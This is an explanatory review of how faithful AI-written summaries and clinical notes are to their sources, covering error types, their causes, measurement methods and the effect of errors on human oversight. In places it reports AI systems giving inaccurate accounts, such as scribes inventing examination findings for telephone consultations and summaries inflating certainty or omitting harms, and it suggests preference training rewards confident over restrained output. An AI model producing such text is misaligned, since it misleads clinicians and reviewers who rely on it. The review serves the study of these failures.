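# How faithful AI-written text is to its sources, and what its errors do to human oversight

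## What does it mean for a text to be faithful to its source?

In research on computer-generated text, faithfulness is the degree to which a text contains only claims that its source supports and keeps the source's scope and certainty. The source is the document or recording that a system summarises, edits or rewrites. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do much of this work. They produce summaries of articles and meetings, plain-language versions of technical documents, edited drafts, and records that a professional has to check and sign. In medicine, for example, products called ambient scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note.

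A language model takes the source and an instruction ("summarise this in one sentence") as one input. It produces its output in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step the model computes how likely each possible token is to come next, given the source, the instruction and the output so far. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probabilities depend on both the source and what the model learned from its training text, and the basic procedure does not compare the finished sentence with the source.

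### Faithfulness and factuality

Factuality is separate from faithfulness. A statement is factual if it is true of the world, whatever its source contains. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the two and notes that some earlier researchers did not, because they treated the source as the standard of fact. The two conflict when the source is wrong. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a source that dates Google's founding to 2001. Google was founded in 1998, so a model that writes the correct year is unfaithful to the source, and one that repeats 2001 is faithful but wrong.

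Researchers also call the reasoning that many models write out before they answer "faithful" when it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) quotes a 2020 definition by Jacovi and Goldberg, on which a faithful interpretation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) similarly requires an explanation to identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they relate. Faithfulness in this sense concerns the model's internal process, so a summary can match its document perfectly even if the model's account of why it chose those contents is false.

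### One source and six faulty summaries

An invented report of a drug trial is enough to illustrate most of the ways in which a text can depart from its source:

> In a trial of 200 adults over 65, 14 of the 100 people who took the drug fell within six months, against 22 of the 100 who took a placebo. The drug may reduce falls in this age group. Two patients taking it developed kidney problems.

The "may" is there because, with groups this small, a gap of eight people or more would appear in over one trial in ten even if the drug did nothing.

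A faithful one-sentence summary could read: "The drug may reduce falls in adults over 65 (14 of 100 fell, against 22 of 100 on placebo), but two people taking it developed kidney problems." Each version below changes one thing.

| Fault | Faulty summary |
|---|---|
| Contradiction | The drug may reduce falls in adults over 65 (*22 of 100* fell, against *14 of 100* on placebo), but two people taking it developed kidney problems. |
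| Unsupported addition | The drug may reduce falls, *a leading cause of injury*, in adults over 65 (14 of 100 fell, against 22 of 100 on placebo), but two people taking it developed kidney problems. |
| Omission | The drug may reduce falls in adults over 65 (14 of 100 fell, against 22 of 100 on placebo). |
| Certainty inflation | The drug *reduces* falls in adults over 65 (14 of 100 fell, against 22 of 100 on placebo), but two people taking it developed kidney problems. |
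| Overgeneralisation | The drug may reduce falls in *patients* (14 of 100 fell, against 22 of 100 on placebo), but two people taking it developed kidney problems. |
| Framing | The *breakthrough* drug may reduce falls in adults over 65 (14 of 100 fell, against 22 of 100 on placebo), but two people taking it developed kidney problems. |

A contradiction is a statement that conflicts with the source. An unsupported addition is a statement that the source neither supports nor denies, whether or not it is true. The example in the table is true. Certainty inflation means stating a claim more confidently than the source does. Overgeneralisation means extending a claim to more people, times or cases than the source does. The example in the table extends the claim to thirty-year-olds, although none were tested. Framing is selection, emphasis and word choice that favour one reading of the same facts.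 The word "breakthrough" affects how a reader interprets the figures without changing them.

An omission leaves out something in the source that the reader needed. Omissions are hard to fit into the definition of faithfulness because the source can support every word of a summary that has one, as it does in the third summary, which leaves out the kidney problems. *Trust but Verify* (Lamsiyah, Nourbakhsh and Schommer, 2025) counts omitting as unfaithful, along with adding and contradicting. Under a narrower definition that covers only the words on the page, the third summary is faithful, even though it misleads a doctor who relies on it. Because studies differ on this, it is safer to count omissions separately.

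Faults can also build up when a model rewrites a text several times. For example, "adults over 65" may become "older people" and then "patients". Meaning drift is a change in what a text conveys over one or more rewrites that were meant to preserve its meaning.

A careful reader could catch the swapped figures without opening the source, because they contradict the claim, but nothing in the other summary shows that it leaves out the kidney problems.

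### Where the contradiction/addition distinction comes from

Researchers call most unfaithful content "hallucination", and they have older names for the first two faults in the table. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked trained annotators to compare one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles with the articles. The annotators marked every stretch of words that the article did not support and sorted these by the source of the material. "Intrinsic" hallucinations misused material from the article. For example, a system wrote of "former London mayor Sadiq Khan" when the article had mentioned him as a likely candidate for mayor. "Extrinsic" hallucinations added material that was not in the article, such as the first name Nigel for the politician Zac Goldsmith.

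Two years later, a survey by Ji and colleagues defined the terms differently. In their version, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one cannot be verified from it. If an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019, a summary that gives 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. A sentence about Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article never mentions, is an extrinsic one. Their two categories correspond to "contradiction" and "unsupported addition".

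The two versions do not always agree. The BBC article did not confirm whether Khan had ever been mayor, so the phrase about him is intrinsic in the 2020 scheme. In the 2022 scheme it is extrinsic, unless something else in the article contradicts it. *The Map of Misbelief* uses "extrinsic" differently, to mean output with no grounding in the model's training data. Counts of extrinsic hallucinations may therefore not be comparable across papers.

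Researchers disagreed from the start about whether a true addition is a fault. Maynez and colleagues reported no consensus, but favoured accepting true additions that make a summary better. Their data gave this view some support. The human-written summaries in the study were the opening sentences of BBC articles, and 76.9% of them contained something that the rest of the article did not support. A rule against all unsupported additions would exclude about three-quarters of those sentences, which seems too strict. However, over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations from the systems they tested were false, though those systems were all far weaker than current models.

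*Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* (Qi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) calls true additions "factual hallucinations". A typical one adds "a city of the United Kingdom" to a mention of Belfast. This is harmless, but someone checking the summary can't verify it from the source and must look elsewhere. That extra work is the best argument for marking true additions, even where a reader would welcome them.

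### Inference, simplification and mistaken sources

Maynez and colleagues did not count a statement as unfaithful if a reader could infer it from the document. Otherwise, a summary could only quote its source. In the drug trial, a reader can infer by subtraction that "eight fewer people fell in the drug group." "The drug prevented eight falls" does not follow, because it assumes that the drug caused the difference, and because the trial counted people who fell rather than falls.

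*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) expresses this in logical terms. Let D be the document, E the available outside knowledge, and s a sentence of the summary.

- If D alone implies s, the sentence has support. The support is explicit when every event, relation or state in s has an equivalent in D, and implicit otherwise.
- If D implies that s is false, the sentence is "Contradicting".
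- If D alone does not imply s, but D and E together do, it is "Out-Dependent".
- If D does not rule s out, and even D and E together do not imply it, it is "Fabricated".

In their example of an Out-Dependent sentence, an article reports that Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket, and the summary says he won the Masters Tournament six times. Only a reader who knows that Masters winners receive a green jacket can confirm that. Two annotators applied the scheme to 2,044 sentences from a range of models, the newest of them GPT-5, and found explicit support for 61%, implicit support for 13%, and outside dependence for 9%. A strict reader and a knowledgeable one could reasonably disagree about that last 9%. The category is broader than the golf example suggests. By the formal definition, it also includes "a leading cause of injury", which adds a fact rather than interpreting anything in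 the trial report.

Other papers draw the line between faithful and unfaithful text differently. *Averaging Bias* (2026) uses a model judge, which is a language model that decides whether a text is faithful to its source. The judge's instructions are to accept only what the source directly supports or trivially entails, and to reject a sentence when in doubt. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) gives a separate label, "ambiguous", to sentences that rest on unstated common sense or a social value.

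Simplification raises a similar problem. Replacing "placebo" with "dummy pill" changes no claim. Replacing "adults over 65" with "older adults" loses the number but roughly keeps the group, while "patients" loses the group. A summary has to leave things out, so an omission is a fault only if the reader needed what is missing, and people disagree about what readers need. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) accept that a concise clinical note can legitimately drop facts from the consultation. When they had two AI models grade how much each detail mattered without written criteria, the models' agreement was only 0.18 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A different pair of models, given a written rubric, reached 0.66. Human experts also disagree. In *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact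 on Healthcare* (2025), one annotator flagged a missing gastric bypass operation, while two others flagged errors in the dates of visits.

Sometimes the source itself contains a mistake. Suppose the trial report had misprinted its 200 participants as 2,000. A summary that silently restored 200 would be more accurate but less faithful. It would also look the same as a summary in which the model had got the number wrong, and a model that makes such corrections will sometimes change a figure that was surprising but right. Keeping the source's figure and flagging the conflict avoids both problems. Research gives little guidance here because test designers tend to exclude this case by assumption. Qi and colleagues assume that their news articles are correct, and Ding and colleagues assume that document and world knowledge never conflict.

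### The dispute over clinical inference

Medical notes are the hardest case for the definition, because a good note contains more than what the patient and doctor said aloud. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026), written for the medical software vendor Augnito, argues that strict tests of faithfulness penalise sound medicine. In its sample consultation, a patient has burning stomach pain after meals and has taken ibuprofen almost daily for six months. The doctor orders tests and names no disease. The AI-drafted note lists peptic ulcer disease, which Vachhani and colleagues defend as a reasonable inference.

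One study sorts claims into five tiers. It accepts direct statements, paraphrases and reasonable inferences, and treats unfounded speculation and contradictions as errors. On notes from 100 consultations, the average hallucination rate was 35.2% when a model judge counted everything unstated as a hallucination. It was 9.1% when a judge was told to accept reasonable inferences, close to the human annotators' 10.4%.

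This is partly right, since writing "lisinopril" for Zestril, its brand name, is not an error on any sensible definition. But the second judge also had a brand-name rule and access to a medical knowledge base, so the 26-point drop does not measure the effect of inference alone. The judge and the humans may also have objected to different claims, even though their averages were similar.

The sample note is a problem for the paper's argument. The patient had smoked for about fifteen years, and the note records a "15 pack-year history". A pack-year is a pack a day for a year, but nobody in the consultation mentioned how much the patient smoked. The plan also includes considering a specialist referral if symptoms persist, which the doctor never brought up. The paper accepts this as standard care. It may be, but the plan section of a note records what this doctor decided. The paper's table of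 tiers gives "likely" peptic ulcer disease as the acceptable inference, but the sample note drops the "likely" before any test result is in, so it inflates the certainty of something that was already an inference.

Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026), who work for another vendor, Suki AI, take the stricter view in *Objectify, Don't Delete*. They list inference as one of four kinds of hallucination and exempt only benign cases. Clinicians applied this standard to 40 expert-written notes that serve as model answers in a public test set, and after adjudication, 32 contained at least one hallucination. When a second clinician independently relabelled ten of the notes, agreement on which sentences were hallucinated was only moderate (kappa 0.41).

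*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) takes a third position, that no standard is privileged and an error rate is meaningful only alongside the instructions that produced it. In that study, an AI reviewer judged 1,295 suspected errors in notes from three commercial scribes. It upheld 9.3% of them when told to dismiss any it could defensibly refute, and 79.0% when the same model was given the same evidence with lenient instructions.

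They are right about rates, but some cases are not open to argument. Two of the three scribes wrote physical examination findings into notes of telephone consultations, and nobody can infer the results of an examination that never took place. In the cases that are open, it matters who made the inference. When a doctor writes "peptic ulcer disease", the words record the doctor's judgement, but when a model writes them, they are only a proposal until the doctor reads them and agrees. On this view, a model's clinical inference is still an unsupported addition. It can be acceptable if the note marks it as inference and a clinician adopts it, so the clinician's check matters a great deal.

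### Oversight: seeing, noticing and correcting

The reviewer is the person whose job is to check AI-written text before anyone uses it. Reviewing is one part of oversight, which is a person's ability to see what an AI-supported process is doing, notice when it goes wrong and correct it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight in terms of monitoring a system and intervening to reduce risk. It adds that people can intervene only if they recognise that action is necessary and have the means to take it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions for an effective overseer: power to change the outcome, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. Seeing and noticing both fall under knowledge, but they are worth separating because AI-written text can prevent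 one without preventing the other.

Suppose a hospital committee is deciding whether to stock the falls drug, using the model-written summary that leaves out the kidney problems. If the committee receives only the summary, it cannot see what is missing. If the full trial report is attached, members can find the omission, but only by opening the report and comparing the two. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output despite available contrary evidence, makes them less likely to do so. In a phrase that Sterz and colleagues quote, people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A member who does notice the gap then needs the time and authority to get the summary changed or the decision postponed.

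Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but unable to do so. A committee that works from the summary alone is close to that position, because it has full authority to reject the drug but the summary doesn't mention kidneys.

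## Why do language models depart from the text they are given?

Researchers have proposed several causes, and the evidence for them varies a good deal. Some of it is causal, from experiments in which changing one thing, such as the order of the documents or a component inside the model, changes the output. Some is only correlational. Two common explanations, preference training and imitation of genre, are still largely conjecture.

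Chance is the simplest cause. If a wrong figure has a 2% chance of being picked as the next token, about one run in fifty will contain it. Developers can remove most of this randomness by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the software pick the most probable token every time. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with 28 models and 1,800 conversations in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*. Even in the best models' summaries, nearly 4% of claims had no support in the conversation. Many errors therefore occur because the wrong token was the most probable one, rather than by chance.

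### Learned knowledge against the source

A language model is a stack of layers, each with two main parts. Attention, which consists of many parallel units called heads, carries information from earlier positions in the text, including the source, to the position where the model is computing the next token. The feed-forward network then processes the information at that position. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes research in which feed-forward layers act as a memory, where a pattern in the input triggers an association from training. Researchers have changed particular facts in a model by editing these layers, although *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) treats this division of labour between attention and feed-forward layers as a hypothesis to test rather than an exact description.

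Models use a different mechanism to draw on the source. According to *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), they learn a form of copying called induction. When a word has occurred earlier in the text, certain attention heads raise the probability of whatever followed it there. If a summary of the falls trial has reached "14 of the", induction makes "100" more likely, because that comes next in the report. Stored knowledge about drug trials affects the same probabilities and may make something else more likely.

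*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes two ways a model can depart from its source. Attention heads that copy from the source can fail to retain what they copied, or feed-forward layers can overwrite it with stored knowledge. Sun and colleagues (2025) confirmed both with causal tests. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) reproduced a related experiment, in which changing the strength of certain heads changed how often a model gave the true fact from training instead of a false one from its prompt. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) describes a simpler intervention by Minder and colleagues (2025), who found a single direction in one layer's activity that can be adjusted to make a model rely more on its prompt or more on its prior knowledge.

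These experiments show that the competition is real, but not how many errors in summaries it causes. Several of them used short prompts about single facts, such as a country's capital. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) also cites work by Li and colleagues (2025) in which heads that favoured the prompt switched to favouring memory, or the reverse, when the degree of conflict between the two changed slightly. *H-Neurons* (2025) found that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons can predict whether a response will contain a hallucination, but prediction alone does not show that those neurons cause hallucinations.

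Models also usually follow the source when it contradicts their training. *Three Regimes* cites a 2024 study in which models followed a fluent passage over their training in 96% of cases. Even irrelevant text can override what a model has learned. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues (2024), adding such a passage made six models abandon their correct answers in over 60% of cases.

For this reason, learned knowledge probably explains additions better than it explains contradictions. The trial report gives the figures 14 and 22, so the model can copy them. The report does not mention how often falls injure people, so nothing in it competes with the phrase "a leading cause of injury", which presumably follows "falls" in many training texts.

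Certainty inflation could arise in a similar way. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that models asked to judge whether a conclusion followed from a premise sometimes relied on whether the conclusion had appeared in their training data, rather than on the premise in the prompt. If the training data often states that similar drugs reduce falls, a model might write "reduces" where the trial supports only "may reduce". None of these studies shows this happening in summaries of trials. It is also unclear whether such errors would be more or less likely with a completely new drug. A model would have no stored facts about the drug to insert, but *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* (2025) assumes that errors are more likely when an abstract is outside a model's knowledge.

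### Position in a long source

Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, asked whether models are less faithful to the middle of a long source. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and four open models, using samples of 100 examples for five of their six datasets. Most of these examples had five documents or sections. An automatic checker compared each summary sentence with every document and matched it to the one that best supported it, so a document did not score badly just because the summary hardly mentioned it.

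On four datasets of news and scientific papers, faithfulness scores mostly followed a U shape, higher for the first and last documents than for the middle ones. But the curve was closer to a straight line when models had to synthesise ten news articles, and on the sixth dataset Gemini 1.5 Pro was most faithful to the middle documents.

A U shape could simply mean that the middle of a scientific paper is harder to summarise. To separate position from content, Wan and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same documents again with the most important one first, in the middle or last.

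| Dataset | Most important first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNews (news) | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| MultiXScience (scientific papers) | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| ArXiv (scientific papers) | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| PubMed (medical papers) | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| SummHay (very long collections) | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

This is causal evidence that document order affects faithfulness. It is weaker evidence that faithfulness suffers when the important document is in the middle, which was the worst position in only two of the five datasets and the best in two others. The largest effect was on SummHay, whose sources average about 88,000 words. Putting the important document last raised the score there by 21.9 points over putting it first. Wan and colleagues suggest that models concentrate on the end of very long inputs.

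Position also affects what a model leaves out. Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, gave models whole novels, averaging 101,000 tokens, and asked for summaries that answered questions about particular passages. On analytical questions, six models recalled 76% to 90% of the central themes but only 11% to 27% of the fine details. Recall of details fell by up to another ten percentage points when the passage came between a fifth and four-fifths of the way through the book.

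The three-sentence trial report is too short for any of this to matter. A full report of the same trial might be fifty pages long and mention the two kidney cases only once, on page 28, and these models tended to lose details like that.

Wan and colleagues also tested remedies on GPT-4o. Adding "focus on the documents in the middle" to the prompt made summaries more faithful to the middle document on two datasets, but on PubMed, telling the model to focus on the top documents improved faithfulness to the middle document more. More elaborate methods did worse than the ordinary prompt on every dataset. These included summarising each document separately and merging the results, and updating a running summary one document at a time.

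### Errors near the end of a long output

Errors also tend to be more common towards the end of a summary. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had four small models summarise sources of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They broke each summary into short factual claims and used a separate model to score how strongly the source supported each claim, from 0 to 1. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote long summaries of 8,000-token Wikipedia texts, the average score fell from 0.76 in the first fifth of the summary to 0.61 in the last. Scores also fell in short summaries, but by less.

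Summarising does not by itself cause the decline in scores towards the end of a summary. To test whether the end of any summary scores lower because it holds less important and less well-supported material, Yang and colleagues scored human-written summaries of news articles. The human summaries' scores dipped around the middle and recovered, while the scores for Llama's summaries of the same kind of article fell below 0.6 at the end.

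Yang and colleagues' other explanation is that a model draws more on its own earlier sentences and less on the source as the output grows, so small departures lead to later ones. In Llama, the final sentence of the summary received nearly four times as much attention as the first or middle sentence. In Mistral 7B, attention was about even, and the summaries often had their lowest scores near the beginning. This difference fits the explanation, but it is a correlation, and the two models differ in many other ways. The scoring may also exaggerate the decline. It compares each claim with one source sentence at a time, so a closing statement that correctly combines several sentences can get a low score.

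In Yang and colleagues' tests, splitting the source into chunks, summarising each and merging the results raised Llama's score for the last part from 0.64 to 0.75 and cut the gap between that part and the rest from 10.3 points to 2.0. Wan and colleagues had poor results from merging, but they used a different model and most of their summaries ran to about 200 words. Yang and colleagues asked for well over a thousand words, long enough for drift within the output to build up. Merging may therefore help only with long outputs.

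A model like Llama is least reliable near the end of a long text it writes. This doesn't affect a one-sentence summary of the falls trial, but a long plain-language version would probably follow the order of the report, with the benefits first and the side effects near the end.

### Compression

A summary has to leave out most of the source and join what remains, which can attach facts to the wrong thing. Squeezing the trial report's figures into one clause can produce "14 of 200 fell", which has the wrong denominator, or "two patients who fell developed kidney problems", which links two facts that the report keeps separate. This may be how the BBC summary turned Sadiq Khan from a likely candidate into a "former London mayor".

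*Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, describes summaries that paraphrase as more prone to error than those that extract whole sentences. Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, compared several ways of prompting GPT-4.1 across eight datasets and found that the methods that reworded the source most had the lowest faithfulness scores. The methods also differed in other ways, so the rewording may not have caused the lower scores. In one case, a guide to cutting vegetables recommended pieces of two to three inches for cooking and allowed longer ones for eating raw. A method that summarised the guide in chunks and then merged the summaries gave two to three inches for everything. The same method could drop "adults over 65" from a summary about the falls drug if the age limit and the result were in different chunks.

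Results from Zhou and colleagues suggest that compression causes more omissions than false statements. The meetings they studied averaged about 10,000 tokens and the everyday chats about 215, so the meetings needed far more compression. Yet the conversation supported 97.6% of GPT-4o's claims about meetings, against 93.9% of its claims about chats, and the other 27 models showed the same pattern. GPT-4o's summaries included only 36.5% of the key facts from the meetings, compared with 74.1% of those from the chats. Zhou and colleagues attribute the errors about chats to the chats' informal, open-ended style.

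### Preference training and imitation of genre

After training a language model on a large body of text, developers usually train it further on human preferences. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which one they would prefer, and the developers adjust the language model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly.

Someone comparing summaries of the falls trial without reading the report might reasonably prefer "the drug reduces falls" because it is clear, and like the remark about injuries because it seems informative. They could not tell that the summary left out the kidney problems. Over many such comparisons, training would reward summaries that are fluent, confident and seem complete over ones that show restraint.

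This is plausible, but the support for it here is indirect. Deng and colleagues noticed that the larger Claude 3.5 model was no more faithful than the smaller one, and suggested that the aims of this later training may matter more than size, but they did not test the idea. A direct test would train copies of one model with and without preference data and compare how faithful their summaries are.

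Replacing the human raters with a model judge may not help. Yuan and Zhang had a GPT-based judge and human raters score five systems for faithfulness out of 5. The judge gave all of them between 4.96 and 4.99, while the human scores ranged from 3.98 to 4.42. A model trained on that judge's scores would get almost no extra reward for being more faithful. Rewarding correct final answers reinforces the steps that led to them, even when the source does not support those steps. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) found that small reasoning models often reached the right answer about a passage through such unsupported steps. Developers can instead reward faithfulness, as Roit and colleagues did in 2023 by scoring summaries on whether the source entails them.

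Models also imitate the kind of text that the user asks for. A model asked for a news item about the falls trial imitates news writing, which may mean adding "breakthrough" and leaving out "may". Imitating human summaries can be enough to cause additions, since most of the human-written BBC summaries in Maynez and colleagues' study contained additions too. Yuan and Zhang also found that, across their methods and models, output closer to human-written summaries tended to be less faithful (a correlation of −0.69). But the reasoning models account for much of that pattern, and the plain prompt did fairly well on both measures, so the link to genre remains a conjecture.

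### Are reasoning models more faithful?

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This greatly improves their mathematics and programming, but the evidence is mixed on whether it helps them check a summary against its source.

Zhou and colleagues report the broadest comparison. In the table, completeness is the share of key facts that a summary included, and faithfulness is the share of the summary's claims that the conversation supported.

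| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Completeness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 60.1% → 71.7% | 96.2% → 95.7% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct → Thinking | 59.8% → 68.9% | 95.3% → 93.9% |
| GLM-4.6 Instruct → Thinking | 57.3% → 61.7% | 95.5% → 95.5% |
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 59.6% → 81.7% | 96.3% → 96.4% |

The reasoning models left out much less, and their claims were about as faithful or slightly less so. Zhou and colleagues conclude that reasoning increases the risk of hallucination. That conclusion seems too strong for differences of at most 1.4 points, especially since GPT-4o and GPT-5 differ in many ways besides reasoning.

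The software company Vectara reports a larger gap on its public leaderboard, which measures the share of summaries that an automatic detector marks as hallucinated. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6% when Google released it in late 2025. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 were also above 10%, while the small Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had a rate of 3.3%. Earlier that year, Vectara's *DeepSeek R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek V3* reported a rate of 14.3% for R1, well above V3's.

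Part of the gap may come from counting summaries that contain errors instead of counting incorrect claims. If each claim has a 4% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a summary with 10 claims has a 34% chance of containing an error. With 22 claims, about the average in Zhou and colleagues' study, the chance is 59%. A model that includes more facts will therefore look worse even if each claim is equally reliable. Vectara's prompt limits summaries to a fifth of the source's length, which reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it.

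The choice of judge matters too. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), several of them from Vectara, built a second leaderboard in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. It uses FaithJudge, a model judge given human error annotations for other summaries of the same article. Some reasoning models did better on this leaderboard. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists error rates of 6.65% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 9.78% for a later version of R1, against 11.94% for GPT-4.1 and 15.85% for GPT-4o. FaithJudge passed 50 of 84 summaries whose worst fault was adding true information that wasn't in the source. If reasoning models add more true background, a stricter judge would penalise them more. That could explain some of the disagreement between the two leaderboards, but they also use different articles.

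Other studies favour reasoning models, with qualifications. In Yuan and Zhang's tests, GPT-5 had the highest average faithfulness, and o1 and o3 also did better than GPT-4.1 prompted to reason step by step. But raising GPT-5's reasoning effort lowered its faithfulness. Deng and colleagues compared a Qwen model with a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and found the reverse of Zhou and colleagues' pattern. On whole novels, the reasoning version scored 0.128 higher on faithfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, but 0.069 lower on recall.

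The cleanest comparison is in *HalluWorld* (2026), which tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on and off. The models answered questions about controlled scenarios rather than writing summaries. Reasoning cut Opus's errors about what the text directly stated from 3.7% to 1.7%, but raised its errors about causes and consequences from 20.1% to 25.2%. Sonnet changed in the same way. For the falls trial, this suggests that reasoning would help a model keep 14 and 22 in the right groups, but might also make it more likely to write that the drug prevented eight falls.

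## How is faithfulness measured, and how far can the scores be trusted?

The most direct way to measure faithfulness is to have people read each summary beside its source and mark whatever the source does not support. Researchers test automatic methods against these human labels, but producing them takes a lot of work. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used almost 200,000 annotations to score 2,250 summaries of 150 documents. Most published error rates therefore come from software, which has gone through several generations.

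### Comparing words, answers and sentences

The first measures were word-overlap scores such as ROUGE and BLEU, which count the words and short phrases a summary shares with a human-written reference summary, without comparing it to the source. Suppose the reference is the faithful one-sentence summary of the falls trial. The faulty version that swaps 14 and 22 contains the same words, so it matches the reference on 100% of single words and 92% of pairs of neighbouring words. A correct summary in different words would score much lower. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that overlap scores correlate poorly with human judgements of faithfulness. The later BERTScore compares words by their meaning in context, so a synonym no longer counts as a mismatch, but it can still rate an unfaithful summary too highly.

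Question-answering methods, which appeared in 2020, compare a summary with its source instead of with a reference summary. One model writes questions about the summary. Another answers each question twice, once from the summary alone and once from the source alone, and the score depends on how well the answers match. If the summary has swapped the figures, "How many people on placebo fell?" gets the answer 14 from the summary and 22 from the report. The mismatch also shows where the error is. However, a badly written question or a wrong answer can lower a correct summary's score, and a strict comparison may treat "placebo" and "dummy pill" as different answers. If all the questions come from the summary, none will cover kidney problems that the summary leaves out.

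Entailment classifiers, which developed alongside these methods, take two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimate how likely it is that the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. To check a summary, researchers use the source as the premise and each summary sentence as a hypothesis. This needs no questions and separates contradictions from unsupported additions. According to *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026), Falke and colleagues tried it in 2019 and found that classifiers trained on the standard data worked poorly on summaries. FactCC (2020) used training examples with planted errors, such as swapped names. SummaC (2022) compared every summary sentence with every source sentence and combined the results. Like the scoring in Yang and colleagues' study of long outputs, SummaC can give a low score to a sentence that correctly combines several source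 sentences.

Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, used an entailment classifier to score 1,800 clinical-trial summaries that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for doctors, patients and insurers. One score was the average probability of entailment across a summary's sentences, and another was the share of sentences with a probability above 0.5. Giving the models related research abstracts raised that share by 0.013, which was statistically significant (p < 0.0001) but means that only about one more sentence in 77 scored above 0.5.

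An annotator also rated 51 of the outputs on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The lowest average, 1.55, was for unsupported claims. The classifier could not measure two of the other aspects, coverage of the trial's main outcomes and proportionate reporting of its harms, because it checked only the sentences in the summary.

### Counting claims

One sentence can contain several claims, and a single score for the sentence does not show which of them is wrong. Methods such as FActScore, from 2023, split a text into short statements of one fact each and check them separately. Researchers can then calculate two fractions:

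support = supported claims / all claims in the summary

coverage = key facts included / key facts in the source

Papers often call support "faithfulness" or "precision", and coverage "completeness" or "recall". Here is a summary of the falls trial with two faults:

> The drug reduces falls in adults over 65: 14 of 100 fell, against 22 of 100 on placebo.

| Claim in the summary | Does the report support it? |
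|---|---|
| The drug reduces falls in adults over 65 | No, the report has "may reduce" |
| 14 of 100 people on the drug fell | Yes |
| 22 of 100 people on placebo fell | Yes |

Support is 2/3, or 67%. For coverage, suppose the report has four key facts: the drug may reduce falls in adults over 65, 14 of 100 people on it fell, 22 of 100 on placebo fell, and two people on the drug developed kidney problems. The summary includes all but the kidney problems, so coverage is 3/4, or 75%.

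The word "reduces" lowers support but not coverage. Min and colleagues count a key fact as included if it can be inferred from the summary, and a reader told that the drug reduces falls can infer that it may reduce them. A scorer who required the summary to match the key fact's level of certainty would put coverage at 2/4.

Two common ways to judge a whole summary from the scores of its claims are to take the mean score or the lowest one. If supported claims score 1 and unsupported claims score 0, a summary with two supported claims and one unsupported claim has a mean of 0.67 and a lowest score of 0. It would pass a rule that requires most claims to be supported, but fail one that requires all of them to be. Most benchmarks define faithfulness by the lowest score.

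A hospital committee should prefer the worst-claim rule here because the unsupported claim is the conclusion the committee would act on. But the rule would also fail a summary whose only fault was the phrase "a leading cause of injury", and it fails long summaries more often than short ones.

The mean is easy to raise without correcting any errors. Adding the kidney problems to this summary would bring support to 3/4, although "reduces" would still be wrong. Counting "the participants were over 65" as a separate claim would also bring it to 3/4, with no change to the text. In *Averaging Bias*, automatic splitting produced almost five claims per sentence, so a sentence with one wrong number could still score about 80%. This makes it hard to compare support figures from papers that split text differently.

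A model that copied the whole report would score 100% on both support and coverage. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that a model could avoid hallucinations by copying its source. Min and colleagues add a third score, for conciseness.

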